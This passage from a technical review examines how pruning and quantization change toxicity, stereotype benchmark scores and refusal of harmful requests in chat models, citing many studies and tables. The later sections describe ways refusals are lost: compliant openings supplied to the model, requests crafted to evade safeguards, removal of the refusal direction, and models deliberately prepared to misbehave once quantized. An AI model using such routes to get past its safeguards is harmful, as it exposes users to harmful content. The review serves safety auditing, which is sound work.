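To test these, they distilled GPT-2, which has 12 layers, into students with 4 to 10 layers. The fewer layers a student had, the less toxic its text was according to Detoxify. They also pruned some of GPT-2's attention heads but never scored the pruned models for toxicity, so their paper is not evidence that pruning reduces toxicity, although Proskurina and colleagues cite it that way.

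Even for distillation, the evidence for forgetting is weak. Toxicity also fell on prompts from Wikipedia comments that GPT-2 had never trained on, and Xu and Hu acknowledge that simple memorisation cannot explain this. On toxic prompts, GPT-2's average output was also about twice as long as the students', which gave it more chances to produce something toxic. The students' outputs were about equally long, so length cannot explain the differences between them. But the smaller students also had higher perplexity, and Xu and Hu could not rule out that worse language modelling caused the whole decline in toxicity.

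Pruning can badly damage generated text. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, had Llama models continue Wikipedia passages and counted how often one repeated phrase took up much of the output. One continuation repeated "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" over and over.

| Model | Sampling from likely tokens | Always choosing the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
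| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models repeated themselves this often even after fine-tuning meant to repair them. Xu and colleagues also always chose the most likely token, the setting that produces the most repetition. They did not repair their models, but most of the models had lost scattered weights rather than whole parts of the network, so the exact repetition rates may not apply to them.

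Lee and colleagues explain the increase with two probabilities: the chance of entering a loop and the chance of staying in it at each step. The second has a much larger effect because it compounds. If a loop has to last 50 steps to dominate the text, it has an 8% chance of lasting that long when the chance of staying at each step is 95%, and a 61% chance when it is 99%. Pruning can raise the chance of staying this much by making one continuation much more likely than alternatives to which the original model gave almost the same probability.

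Damage of this kind can have little effect on multiple-choice answers. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight of the feed-forward layers from the chat model Mistral-7B. Its average score fell from 69.3 to 64.3 on multiple-choice tests, but from 22.3 to 0.8 on tests that required written answers. On a multiple-choice test, the model compares a few tokens at a single step, whereas to write an answer it has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. This could explain why BBQ still detected stereotypes in models whose generated text had become incoherent.

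These findings suggest that heavy magnitude pruning lowers toxicity by breaking the model's text rather than by making the model forget toxic text. If pruning generally caused such forgetting, SparseGPT and Wanda should also have lowered toxicity on ToxiGen, but they raised it.

Perplexity cannot show which outputs are broken. With 2:4 pruning, Llama-2-13B had similar perplexity after magnitude pruning (8.9) and SparseGPT (9.1), but its ToxiGen toxicity was 6.6% with magnitude pruning and 10.7% with SparseGPT. A fairer test would count repetitive or incoherent continuations separately, then compare toxicity among the readable ones. Neither Lee and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured toxicity, so their results show that the damage occurs but not how much of the drop in toxicity it causes.

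### Pruning newer models

Rath and Maliakkal tested three newer chat models on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, asking each question five times. Pruning Mistral-7B by 50% with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28% to 52%. The same pruning barely changed that share in Google's Gemma-2-9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, although their perplexity rose more.

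As in the earlier BBQ example, part of this rise may come from the model answering "unknown" less often, since random picks between the two people would be stereotyped half the time. The results for separate topics are more convincing, because the pruned Mistral model gave stereotyped answers to 62% of questions about age and 59% of those about social class, more than random picks would produce.

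After 70% pruning, all three models gave many more stereotyped answers, but most of the increase seems to come from guessing. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how one-sided the answers were when the model named a person.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, before and after | "Unknown" answers, before and after | Stereotyped share of answers naming a person |
|---|---|---|---|
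| Gemma-2-9B | 7% → 33% | 93% → 34% | 92% → 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% → 41% | 61% → 27% | 71% → 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 15% → 38% | 80% → 27% | 74% → 52% |

Gemma's answers are what random picks among the three options would produce. The researchers also report that 48% to 59% of the questions that had never received a stereotyped answer received at least one after this pruning. Guessing would have a similar effect, though the researchers treat these answers as new biases. If a model guessed afresh on each of five attempts, 87% of questions would get at least one stereotyped answer, and if it repeated its first guess, 33% would. Users would see more stereotyped answers whatever the cause.

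Proskurina and colleagues measured how often models correctly chose "unknown" on BBQ. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 76% to between 67% and 69% when the three standard methods removed one weight in every four. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed within about a point of its original 86% and dropped to 64% only when SparseGPT removed half of its weights in a 2:4 pattern.

Results on a second benchmark, UnQover, sometimes differed from those on BBQ. Wanda made Llama look more biased on BBQ, but it raised Llama's accuracy from 30% to 42% on a version of UnQover that allowed "not stated" as an answer, which suggests less bias. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy on that test to 18%.

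Calibration data may explain some of these differences. Proskurina and colleagues calibrated on StereoSet, a small collection of stereotyped sentences and their opposites, while Rath and Maliakkal used web text. When Proskurina and colleagues added 256 ordinary chat dialogues to the calibration data for the 2:4 build of Qwen pruned with SparseGPT, its accuracy on UnQover rose from 28% to 42%. However, *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of how fairly pruned models summarise opinions, found that the pruning method mattered more than the calibration data.

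The results may also be uneven because safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) cites research that traced biased output in some contexts to very few neurons, and in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights linked to unsafe output raised a model's refusal rate from 56% to 93%. A general pruning method might remove such weights in one model and keep them in another.

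Neither Rath and Maliakkal nor Proskurina and colleagues tested for implicit hate in generated text. Some papers introduce new pruning methods without testing for harmful output at all. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method preserves performance on general reasoning benchmarks, but acknowledges that the method's effects on bias and toxicity are still unclear.

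## What quantization does to toxicity and stereotypes

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Xu and colleagues found that it changed toxicity and stereotyped answers less than pruning did, but they tested only three quantized versions of each model. Later studies tested more methods and found larger effects at 3 bits and below.

### How rounding works

A quantization method divides the weights into groups and gives each group its own set of allowed values. Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent 16 values, with 15 steps between the lowest and the highest, so each step is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. The allowed values are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on, and a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10.

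| Bits | Allowed values | Step | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.107 | 0.054 |

The file stores each weight as a whole number, here from 0 to 15. The value 0.10 is stored as 8, because −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. To convert the stored numbers back, the software needs the group's step (scale) and lowest value (offset). If each takes 16 bits and 64 weights share them, they add 32 ÷ 64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a 4-bit weight takes up 4.5 bits in total.

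A single large weight can make rounding coarser for its whole group. If the highest weight were 3.00 instead of 0.45, the step would be 0.22, and weights of 0.05 and 0.12 would both become 0.14. Smaller groups limit this effect but need more scales and offsets.

### GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, only rounds each weight to the nearest value the format can store. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, much as SparseGPT does when it removes weights. For example, if two inputs nearly always have the same value and rounding lowers the first input's weight from 0.12 to 0.10, GPTQ can add 0.02 to the second input's weight before rounding it.

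AWQ uses activations to find the most important weights and scales them so that they lose less precision. In the example group, it might double the 0.12 to 0.24 and halve the corresponding input, which leaves their product unchanged. The 0.24 rounds to 0.25, which with the halved input has the same effect as a weight of 0.125, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

SmoothQuant makes it easier to quantize activations as well as weights. A few activations are much larger than the rest, and covering them makes the quantization steps too coarse for the others. SmoothQuant divides the large activations by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. With a factor of 10, an activation of 60 and a weight of 0.1 become 6 and 1.0, which have the same product.

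### Toxic text written to order

Marcuzzi and colleagues applied these three methods to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, and two DeepSeek models trained to reason before answering, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. They used seven settings and 13 benchmarks. Nine benchmarks test stereotypes, fairness, toxicity or sentiment, and the other four test knowledge and mathematics.

The table shows the results for Llama. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the BBQ score is for ambiguous questions. The last column shows how many of Llama's continuations a judge model rated coherent and relevant when the task was to write toxic text.

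| Setting | MMLU accuracy | BBQ bias score | Toxicity rate | Usable continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 62.0% | 5.7 | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 62.9% | 5.9 | 89.4% | 98.5% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 65.9% | 5.3 | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 64.8% | 7.0 | 76.6% | 92.5% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 58.5% | 6.3 | 87.0% | 98.7% |
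| AWQ, 3-bit | 42.6% | 13.0 | 52.4% | 75.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 47.5% | 2.3 | 24.8% | 51.2% |

The software could only simulate the last two settings. It rounded the values but stored them at full precision, so these results show the effect of rounding on models that did not take up less memory.

The researchers instructed Llama to swear, act evil and make every response offensive, and then to write toxic content about a particular person. They also started each reply with the opening of a Wikipedia sentence for the model to continue. Under these conditions, Llama wrote toxic text nine times in ten, which is more often than it normally does. The toxicity rate therefore measures how well a model follows instructions to be abusive, so a model that has become worse at following instructions will score lower.

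Under more ordinary conditions, the rate is much lower and hardly changes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot. It produced toxic output for 2.6% of them at 16 bits and 2.4% at 4 bits, a difference of one response. Two other runs of the 4-bit version gave 2.0% and 1.7%, so random variation between runs was larger than the apparent effect of quantization.

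The large drop in the experiment by Marcuzzi and colleagues also has more than one cause. They excluded unusable continuations before calculating the toxicity rate. Counting all the prompts, Llama wrote usable toxic text for about 88% before quantization and 40% with 3-bit AWQ. Its continuations became shorter, from 220 tokens on average to 120, but this does not explain the drop. When the researchers limited the original model to 50, 100 or 150 tokens, it was still more toxic than quantized versions that wrote about the same amount.

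Some of the text that no longer counted as toxic was still hostile. In one example, the original model's text about an American actor contained swearing and a long run of other insults, and Toxic-BERT scored it 0.93. The 3-bit build's text called him "completely useless" and his films a waste of time and money, but it contained no swearing and scored 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5. A build that replaced slurs with insinuations about a group could also appear less toxic.

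Toxicity did not fall in every model. In another test, the models had to continue an abusive message while posing as a member of a particular group. Llama's toxicity rate fell from 98.8% to 74.7% with 3-bit AWQ, but the Llama-based DeepSeek model's rate rose from 51.7% to 58.9%.

The increase in Llama's BBQ score is also hard to interpret. A model that picked answers at random would score about 0, so guessing alone cannot explain a score of 13.0. Llama may have become more one-sided, or the same preference may have shown more often because it answered "unknown" less. The researchers do not report the separate counts that would show which happened. The 3-bit build also gave no readable answer to 22% of the BBQ questions, compared with 1.6% for the original. Qwen's bias score stayed at 2.2 with the same 3-bit method.

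### Why likelihood tests showed less bias

Quantization seemed to reduce stereotyping in tests based on sentence probabilities. RedditBias contains sentence pairs such as "my mom is a nurse" and "my dad is a nurse". The original Llama assigned the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 73.4% of pairs, and the 3-bit AWQ build did so in 66.7%. A model with no overall preference would score 50%.

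Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantization made the model less certain, not fairer. It lowered the probability of the stereotyped and the opposite sentences by similar amounts. An equal fall in every pair would have left the preferences unchanged, so some pairs must have changed order, and even random changes would move the score towards 50%. If rounding reversed one pair in seven at random, a score of 73.4% would fall to 66.7% without reducing the prejudice the model had learned.

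Similar errors can have the opposite effect on BBQ. A model that already answers "unknown" to an ambiguous question can only get worse on that question. If an error makes it name a person instead, any remaining preference for the stereotype shows in the score.

A quantized model can make a stereotyped error and then defend it in a written explanation. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models who "her" refers to in a sentence about an attendant who "smiled at the driver and reminded her" to pick up the boss. A 3-bit version of a Qwen-based model chose the attendant, whose job is more often associated with women, and argued that "her" could not mean the driver. It answered correctly when the pronoun was "him", and the original model answered correctly in both cases.

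Uncertainty may also explain some earlier findings. In 2023, Gonçalves and Strubell tested the older models BERT and RoBERTa with 8-bit weights and activations and found that quantization reduced bias. However, they measured bias only from the models' probabilities and internal representations of text. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites another 2023 study of such models by Ramesh and colleagues, which found mixed results.

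### Answers that flip while averages stay flat

An average can stay the same even when many answers change. If 70 of 1,000 answers go from unbiased to biased and another 70 go the other way, 14% of the answers have changed, but the share that are biased is the same.

Hua and colleagues looked for such changes in ten chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each quantized in five ways. On multiple-choice questions, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, so random sampling could not have caused any of the changes. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of the answers on BBQ changed.

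The researchers measured how uncertain a model was between K options with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log p ÷ log K

Here p is the probability of each option. With two options, the entropy H is 1 when both have a probability of 0.5 and about 0.47 when one has a probability of 0.9. On BBQ, quantization changed 21% of the answers with an entropy above 0.66, but only 6% of those at 0.33 or below. On another benchmark, where the models answered with near certainty that they could not tell, it changed fewer than 1% of the answers.

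To test whether uncertainty causes the changes, Hua and colleagues trained some versions of a small Qwen model to be more certain about BBQ questions and others to be less certain, then quantized them. The less certain versions changed more of their answers after quantization. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have altered more than the model's certainty.

Quantization did not make the models more uncertain overall, since the spread of entropy across questions barely changed. This qualifies the explanation given by Marcuzzi and colleagues but does not contradict their measurements, because a model can assign lower probabilities to two sentences and still be just as certain in choosing between them. The stronger evidence is that the answers most likely to change are those the original model was uncertain about.

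The same problem affects language models used as detectors. Hua and colleagues also asked the models whether texts were toxic or stereotyped. The published rates imply that quantization reversed about 10% of these judgements on one dataset and 8% on a set of Jigsaw comments. Nearly all the reversed judgements had high uncertainty. The results do not separate implicit from explicit hate. If models are less certain about implicit posts, as seems likely, quantization would reverse more of their judgements about those posts.

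Two other results from the study need more caution because they are the extremes among many builds and groups. One build gave 14.1 percentage points fewer biased answers about short people, and another gave 18.6 points more about men. Averaged over all the builds, the changes were −1.1 and +1.6 points, respectively. BBQ also has only 64 ambiguous questions about short people, so 14.1 points is nine answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues compared larger groups and found mostly similar effects across them.

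Changes in written responses are also less certain, because Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide which responses were harmful. When a person checked 200 pairs of responses, only 64% of the changes Llama Guard had flagged were real.

### Comparing 8, 4 and 3 bits

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) compared three chat models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They asked the same 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions as in their pruning study, again five times each. The table shows the share of questions that received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization, among those that had received none from the original model.

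| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Few answers changed at 8 bits, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the increase at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal argue that perplexity fails to reveal the damage. This is true of Mistral at 4 bits, but an engineer would notice most of the perplexity increases at 3 bits. Their abstract gives the perplexity increase at 4 bits as below 3% for all three models, which contradicts the results in the table. Perplexity is still a poor guide to which model is affected most, since Qwen's rose more than Mistral's at 3 bits even though far fewer of Qwen's answers changed.

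Rath and Maliakkal suggest that quantized models lose the ability to withhold judgement and return to stereotypes from their original training data. On average, quantizing to 3 bits raised stereotyped answers from 17.5% to 24.2% and lowered "unknown" answers from 76.4% to 63.1%. The remaining answers, which contradict the stereotype, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Both kinds of answer rose by almost the same amount, so although the models guessed more often, their guesses were not more one-sided overall.

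Hua and colleagues also found that 4-bit quantization is much riskier than 8-bit. 8-bit round-to-nearest quantization significantly changed 2% of the average bias scores, while the 4-bit methods significantly changed between 9% and 13% of them. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Quantization's effect on toxicity depends on the method and the model as well as the bit width, so developers cannot assume that two 4-bit builds will behave alike. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantizing Qwen's weights to 8 bits left its toxicity rate within 1.3 percentage points of the original 56.5%, but quantizing the activations to 8 bits as well cut it to 30.2%. At 4 bits, GPTQ lowered Qwen's rate to 25.6%, while AWQ lowered it only to 50.4%. AWQ lowered Llama's rate more than GPTQ did.

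### How quantized models respond to stereotypes

These toxicity rates and multiple-choice scores do not show whether quantized models write more implicit hate. Toxic-BERT can miss hostile text that contains no swear words, and BBQ does not test what models write about groups in open-ended text.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models challenge a stereotype or elaborate on it. In one part of the benchmark, a model is asked to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5 and a version of Gemini, label the response a rebuttal if it challenges or corrects the stereotype or declines to continue the article, and an endorsement if it presents the stereotype as true.

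One opening claims that followers of Cheondoism, a Korean religion, put their beliefs before their children's welfare. The original version of Qwen3.6-27B continued by writing that the religion has roots in humanism and social justice. A 1-bit model based on it wrote that many of the children show signs of social anxiety. The second continuation demeans a religious group without a slur or a threat, so it is much closer to implicit hate than the swearing in the experiment by Marcuzzi and colleagues.

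Ferrara calculated the actual bits per weight from each model's files, because builds often keep some parts at higher precision. The two builds labelled "3-bit" had 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, based on Claude's labels.

| Build | Actual bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Answers that only repeat the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
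| Qwen, "4-bit" | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 | Under 1% |
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 4, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 | Under 1% |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | 26% |
| Qwen, "1.75-bit" | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 53% |
| Gemma 4, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 6% or less |
| Bonsai, 1-bit model based on Qwen | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 6% or less |

Down to 4.0 bits, the models rebutted stereotypes about as often as before. At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttals fell sharply in every build, but the two Qwen builds often repeated the opening instead of responding to it. A judge can mistake this repetition for agreement. Claude labelled 123 such answers from the Qwen builds as endorsements before Ferrara added a rule against doing so.

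The increase in endorsements is less certain than the loss of rebuttals. Gemma's increase was 5.0 points when Gemini judged the answers and 16.9 when Claude did. Bonsai's increase was large with either judge, but its developers retrained it to work at 1 bit instead of just rounding Qwen's weights, so the retraining may be responsible. One person checked 80 of the answers and found fewer rebuttals than either judge, though the overall endorsement rate from Claude's judgments was close to that person's.

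Counting endorsements can also miss implicit hate. In another part of the benchmark, models write advice, stories and posts in response to requests that contain an assumption about a group. Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 11.6 points there, but its endorsements rose by only 1.8. More often, it followed the request. A story can rely on a stereotype without stating it, and the label for such compliance does not show whether the result is demeaning.

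Ferrara tested no build between 2.8 and 4.0 bits per weight. An ordinary 3-bit build with groups of 64 weights, like those of Rath and Maliakkal, has about 3.5 bits per weight and falls within that gap.

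## Whether refusal of harmful requests survives quantization

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually check that it refuses harmful requests, but many people run a 4-bit copy that nobody has checked. Some of these copies refuse less often than the original model, some more often, and others about as often. The experiments mostly use mixed sets of harmful requests, so they measure refusal in general and provide little evidence about implicit hate.

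### Why small errors can tip a refusal

The first few tokens of a reply largely decide whether it is a refusal. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.51 to a first token that begins an apology and 0.49 to one that begins a helpful answer. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model refuses. A rounding error that moves 0.02 from the first token to the second would make it answer instead. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the model would still refuse after the same error.

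*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites Razan and Shivam, who found that 4-bit rounding reversed the refusals that were weakest in the original model. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in bias tests, where uncertain answers were the most likely to change.

Refusal also depends heavily on a single direction in the model's activations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested this on several models, including Qwen2.5-3B, which normally refused 84% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. With the direction removed, it refused none of 572 harmful requests. When the researchers added a refusal direction to its activations, it refused 99.5% of 1,000 harmless requests. Rounding is a much smaller change than these, but it could still alter whether the model refuses a borderline request.

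### Audits that disagree

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Most of the builds were in formats used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The first number in a llama.cpp format's name is its nominal number of bits, so Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format. The AWQ and GPTQ builds also used 4 bits. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, with refusals labelled by a judge model. The last column counts builds whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points on the study's main measure while text quality fell by no more than 2 points.

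| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Refusal fell, quality held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

Q4_K_M therefore seems much safer than AWQ or GPTQ at a similar size. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further checks and does not recommend using the format without testing it. The measured refusal rate also depended on how refusals were counted. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the rates from matching typical phrases and from the judge differed by 65 points, which is more than any change from quantization in the judge's results.

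The largest losses should be interpreted with caution. On the audit's main measure, refusal fell by 68 points in the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, while its text became 8.5 points more similar to reference answers. Quantization should not improve a model that much, so the original and quantized models may have run under different conditions. Kadadekar also had no 16-bit version of some models and used the most precise available build as the baseline.

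Two other audits differ on which methods are riskiest. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models, using human labels for 4,268 answers. No method was consistently the safest across models, bit widths and benchmarks, but methods that continue training the model while rounding it tended to do worse. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every technique it tested reduced safety, and that methods that round a finished model reduced it most. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

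These audits used different models, builds and ways of labelling replies, so their results could differ even if each is accurate for what it tested. To find out what causes a change, a researcher has to keep these constant and change only the weights.

### The 8-bit control

In November 2026, Kaya compared three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their quantized builds, using the same prompts for each original and its builds. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not cause any differences. Kaya also specified the main tests before collecting the data for them.

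An 8-bit build served as a control, because it predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The table compares the 8-bit builds with their originals, based on a judge model's assessments.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with exactly the same text | 8% | 35% | 7% |
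| Prompts whose label changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in the rate of harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Up to a tenth of the labels changed, but the changes from refusing to answering nearly cancelled out those from answering to refusing. None of the three changes in the overall rate was statistically significant. Even a nearly perfect copy of a model would answer some requests that the original refused, so a list of such requests is weak evidence that quantization made the model less safe, unless it is compared with the requests that the copy newly refuses.

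Ordinary sampling has a similar effect. When Kaya ran the original Llama model twice with random sampling, the labels differed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build.

### Two changes in opposite directions

Kaya's main 4-bit format used round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights. Besides the test with a supplied opening, Kaya ran one in which the models wrote their entire replies to 400 requests designed to get around their safeguards. The table shows the change in the share of replies that complied.

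| Model | Opening supplied | Model begins the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant in these two tests. With the opening supplied, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, 6.2 points more than the original's 18.0%. Without the opening, the rates on the same requests were 4.3% and 1.6%, so the 4-bit build was also slightly less safe in more ordinary use.

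Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, with the original complying with 45.0% of the 400 requests and the 4-bit build with 34.8%. The original complied with 54 requests that the 4-bit build did not, and the 4-bit build complied with 13 that the original did not. If quantization had no overall effect, those 67 requests would have split about evenly. The 8-bit build's rate differed from the original's by only 1.3 percentage points.

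The 4-bit build of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same evasive style, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so the change did not make it safer in a useful sense. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The 4-bit build seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a request without getting better at identifying its purpose. Kaya had not planned the comparison on evasive harmless requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

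The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain. Kaya labelled 800 replies from the supplied-opening test without knowing which build had produced them, and the weighted result for Qwen2.5-3B was a rise of 19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. Part of the gap comes from replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya usually counted these as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

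Weighting also makes the estimate from human labels unstable. Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently, but only 50 of the 461 pairs that it had labelled the same. The pairs with different labels contribute only 4.4 of the estimate's 19.4 points. In most of the pairs with matching labels, the judge had labelled neither reply harmful, and each of these that Kaya checked represents about 16 requests. A few pairs therefore account for most of the estimate, and its 95% interval runs from 6 to 33 points. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for its size, because both sets of labels show one, as do those from a second judge model, Llama Guard.

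### Reversing and shuffling the rounding error

These results could have two explanations. Each model may have a weak point that any disturbance of the same size would expose, or the change may depend on the particular errors that rounding produced. Kaya built models with artificial errors to distinguish between the two.

If a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10, the error is −0.02. Kaya's reversed build reverses the error, which makes the weight 0.14. The half-size and double-size builds make it 0.11 and 0.08. Three shuffled builds move the errors to different weights within each group of 64, and three others replace the errors with random numbers of the same overall size. All these builds store their weights at 16 bits, so only the errors differ.

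| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B begins the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error, half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

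Shuffled and random versions of the error, which were the same size, had an average effect close to zero, so the error's size alone does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B became less safe. Reversing the error reversed the effect in both models, and larger errors produced larger effects. Whether each model becomes more or less safe therefore depends on the pattern of the rounding error.

Some individual errors had large effects that are not visible in the averages. One shuffled error made Llama comply 7.3 points less often, and one random error made it comply 6.5 points more often. On average, the three shuffled errors produced about half of Llama's real change, so part of that change may come from features that shuffling preserves. Neither reversed build differed significantly from the original on its own, although both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. Six artificial errors per model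 are also too few to show that rounding errors are generally worse than random ones. A 4-bit build may be one draw from a wide range of possible outcomes, in which case applying another method to the same model could give a different result.

### Why bit width and text quality are poor guides

Kaya's results for other formats fit that interpretation. The table shows how much each build's perplexity rose on the original model's replies to harmless prompts, and how much its compliance changed in the same two tests. Kaya could not measure perplexity the same way for Q4_K_M, which ran in different software.

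| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.5 | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +8% | +4.8 | +3% | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | −16.0 |

MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity the most but left its compliance unchanged. For Llama, AWQ and round-to-nearest had the same number of bits and almost the same perplexity, yet only round-to-nearest changed compliance significantly. Extra bits do not explain why Q4_K_M did well either, because a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 32 weights also used 5.0 bits per weight, and its compliance rose by 4.1 points.

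The half-size error in Llama is the clearest evidence against relying on perplexity. It raised perplexity by about 0.5%, which an engineer would probably ignore, but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. Kadadekar reached a similar conclusion with other measures of quality. Every pair of quality and safety measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Measuring the refusal direction does not reliably show whether a quantized model has lost refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction in every quantized build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, even in builds that had lost many refusals. Kaya measured how far each build's activations moved along the direction. The activations of the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal, as expected, but those of the MXFP4 build moved nearly as far with no change in the model's behaviour.

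None of Kaya's measurements predicted which 4-bit builds would change, so developers have to test each build against its original. The evidence is limited because Kaya tested only three small models and was the only person to label replies. The judge was also a 4-bit model, from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B.

### Quantizing the key-value cache

Software can also quantize a model's key-value cache. For every token in a conversation, a language model stores two lists of numbers at each layer, called a key and a value, so that it does not have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation and can take up most of the memory when the conversation is long. Quantizing it leaves the weights unchanged but introduces errors while the model is running.

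Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how many of the original model's refusals turned into compliance after quantization, using eleven chat models. The original DeepSeek-7B refused 17 of 19 harmful requests. Of those 17, it complied with one (5.9%) with a 4-bit cache and eleven (64.7%) with a 3-bit cache. On a larger set of 520 requests, the shares were 3.7% and 51.6%, which confirms that refusals drop sharply between 4 and 3 bits.

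The table gives results for several models on the larger set.

| Model | Cache | Perplexity, before and after | Requests refused, before and after | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 4-bit | 6.9 → 7.5 | 93.8% → 91.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | 6.9 → 62.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
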